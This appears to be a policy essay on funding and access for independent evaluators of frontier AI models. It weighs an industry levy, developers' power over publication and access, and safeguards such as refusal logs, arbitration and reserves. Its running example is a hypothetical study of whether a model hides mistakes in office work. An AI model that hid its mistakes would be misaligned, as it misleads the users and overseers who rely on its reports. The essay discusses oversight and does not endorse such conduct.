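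Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that it let evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The university team in the example would be a new evaluator, so Anthropic would reserve the right to approve its reports.

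Public pressure has secured some access for outside evaluators without a law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. These are significant improvements, but the developers chose whom to admit, and they are less likely to invite an unknown university group with an awkward question.

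Access also depends on whether a developer's staff will answer questions. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Whichever account is right, other employees may become more cautious about talking to outsiders.

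Public authority doesn't guarantee access either. Kalkar and colleagues cite a case in which Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an automated system. The agency, which relied on an outside software company to answer such requests, failed to provide credible, complete and timely data. This delayed later audits, even though the auditor general was a state official who didn't need the company's money.

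Finally, the developer can put political pressure on the agency that approves the intermediary's budget. Once the study appears, it can tell the agency that the intermediary wastes money on speculative research. Officials may agree for reasons of their own, and they can cut spending without changing the legal right to collect a fee, as the SEC did when it approved a smaller PCAOB budget for 2026.

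Developers may have more influence earlier, while legislators are writing the law. Wallsten cites research showing that politicians have the most influence over an agency at its creation, because the founders' preferences become part of its rules. Developers are already involved at this stage. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The draft concerned government intervention, not research, but if a levy law used the same threshold to decide which studies qualified, the intermediary couldn't approve a study of hidden mistakes in office work.

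### The case for a levy

Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies should pay for checks on the risks they create and profit from. They want a compulsory pooled fund for independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that would test AI systems. They draw on a 1983 analysis in which Steven Shavell argued that firms doing something risky know more about the danger than others do but may invest too little in studying or reducing it. Some of Kalkar's co-authors work for evaluation organisations that could gain from compulsory funding, but the argument doesn't depend on who receives the money.

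A levy based on revenue is a crude way to charge for risk, though. A careful developer owes as much as a careless one with the same sales, and either can pass the cost on to customers, who would hardly notice a levy of $20 million a year across the industry.

A levy also stops any one company from withdrawing its money, so the intermediary could approve the disputed study without losing $4 million. But it makes the intermediary depend on one legislature instead of five funders. Wallsten warns that any single source of money is a single point of failure and recommends several sources, each with legal protection. An intermediary that got half its income from a levy and half from an appropriation or an endowment would be harder to close, though it would have to satisfy more than one funder.

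Finally, funding from a levy could grow with the industry, whereas an intermediary with a fixed budget has to ask for every increase. This is an advantage if each new model creates more work, but it requires the law to set a rate, which risks a surplus like the British gambling levy's.

### The case against

Wallsten argues that bodies funded by industry drift towards consensus because they need the goodwill of the companies they study. His example is the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and substantially fund. He thinks it has produced useful work but not research that makes its funders uncomfortable.

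A levy answers the objection about money, because a company has to pay it whatever it thinks of the research. But Wallsten believes that reliance on access creates the same pressure, and he designed his own proposed institute of 14 scholars to work without any access to closed models. An access intermediary can't avoid the problem that way. It needs to stay on reasonable terms with developers, so its managers may begin to favour studies that developers will readily accept.

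Smaller developers might also struggle with the cost. Wallsten raises the possibility that safety requirements concentrate development among large firms. A revenue threshold would spare small companies the levy, but not the cost of providing access. A secure research interface that cost $5 million a year to run would take up 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 1 per cent for one with $500 million. The intermediary could pay for the smaller company's interface out of the levy, but the larger companies would then be subsidising a competitor.

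Some people will suspect that developers are buying approval. If the university team finds that the model reports its mistakes honestly, the developer will advertise the result and critics will point to the $4 million. Public funding wouldn't remove this suspicion. Tech Policy Press says that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but aren't independent of industry influence, because CAISI works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's main contact in government. The intermediary could reduce the suspicion by refusing to certify models and by publishing what its researchers couldn't examine.

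The remaining objection is that taxpayers should fund this work, because knowledge about the dangers of AI is a public good, meaning people can benefit from it whether or not they paid. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, suggests that with only about five frontier developers, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new private industry would. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, favours licensed private verifiers because reliable tests don't exist yet and someone has to develop them quickly. Both sources are mainly about who should do the testing, and a levy could pay for either government or private testing.

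The public-good argument is strong for researchers' salaries and basic science but weaker for vetting, contracts and secure facilities, because much of that expense exists only because developers keep their models closed. A company that releases its weights needs no intermediary to let researchers inspect them. It is reasonable to ask companies that benefit from keeping their models closed to cover the extra cost of giving researchers access.

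An alternative is to reward developers for cooperating. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Unlike a levy, this protection would give developers a reason to accept scrutiny. But the developer in the example could stay out of the scheme if it feared the results, and people harmed by misuse of a certified model would lose a possible way to get compensation.

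### Safeguards for the money

If a law fixes the levy for five years, a paper that developers dislike in the second year can't affect the budget until the sixth. Britain's gambling research programme and the FDA's fee agreements already run for five-year terms, but pressure builds as the expiry date approaches. The legislature could set each new sum two years before the old one expires, which would leave time to resolve a dispute without a funding gap.

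A cap on each payer's share achieves little with only five payers, so the law would need to charge more of them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that businesses using AI should also contribute as that market grows. If 1,000 large business customers paid half of the $20 million, each would owe $10,000 and each developer's share would fall to 10 per cent. Many of those customers would want to know whether the model hides its mistakes. The PCAOB's levy on audited companies is a precedent for charging a wider group, but nobody has tested such a levy for AI research.

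Reserves have a better record. FINRA's reserves would let it keep investigating after a sudden loss of income. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents. Neither the payers nor the original evaluators could veto its use. If the developer claimed the university team had made an error, the reserve could fund a second team to repeat the work. That design is untested, although Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already order an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense.

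Under the same proposal, a separate administrator would collect the money and pay evaluators when they completed agreed stages of work. The administrator wouldn't receive the findings, so it couldn't reward evaluators for lenient ones. Britain already partly separates these jobs, since UKRI chooses most of the gambling studies but doesn't collect the levy.

Payers should also have no role in choosing studies, a rule that the Health Effects Institute has followed for decades. A developer still needs a way to object to a particular researcher. Kalkar and colleagues would let a developer challenge an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. In the example, the developer could show that a member of the team advises a rival, and the intermediary could replace her, but the developer couldn't object to the study's question.

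These rules don't stop a reviewer from going easy on a company she hopes to join. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator can't take a job with a developer she has assessed. Cooling-off periods would make recruitment harder for an intermediary that already competes with developers for staff, so it might have to pay people during them.

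### Safeguards for access and publication

The intermediary could publish every refusal, with the date of the request, the access requested, the developer's reason and the time it took to reply. A single refusal proves little, but if one developer rejected 12 of 20 approved studies while the others rejected two or three each, customers and legislators would have reason to ask why. Publishing refusals works less well if all the developers refuse at similar rates.

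Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which would stop the developer from presenting missing data as a finding of no problems. New York's upcoming disclosure rule on outside evaluators doesn't require a list of refusals.

Researchers also need a right to publish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a legal right to publish critical findings among proposed protections against capture. The developer could still ask the researchers to remove a trade secret or a dangerous instruction. An independent arbitrator would decide whether the request was justified, and the researchers would mark any cuts in the paper. This arrangement would be a major change from contracts that require the developer's consent to publish, and it is untested for research inside closed models.

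A levy doesn't help if the team never gets the model, so the law has to require developers to grant access as well as pay. California's September 2026 law lets the state recognise independent verifiers but doesn't require any developer to use one.

The closest precedent is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Researchers must show that their request for a platform's data is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can propose other data that would serve the same purpose. Under Kalkar and colleagues' adaptation for AI, a developer that objected to a request would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Article 40 covers platform data, so it doesn't show whether a similar duty would work for activations and unreleased models.

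The duty would need deadlines. The developer might have ten working days to object and the arbitrator twenty to decide. The developer should also have to preserve the approved copy of the model until the study ends, or it could still block the study by delaying. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for both sides to agree on access terms beforehand, with a process for requesting more access when evaluators find something unexpected. If they found a suspicious pattern in the activations, they could ask for another test without renegotiating the whole contract.

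Developers deserve protection in return. Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on evaluators, controlled environments that restrict copying, and legal penalties for mishandling confidential information. These measures would also make it harder for a developer to cite a general fear of leaks to refuse everyone access.

The penalty for refusing access has to be large enough to deter the developer from refusing. If a developer hopes to sell shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, a study that lowered the price by 0.1% would cost its owners $1 billion. A $4 million levy or a $1 million fine is trivial compared with that loss. A court order to grant access, backed by a ban on selling the model until the developer complied, would be much harder to treat as a cost of going public.
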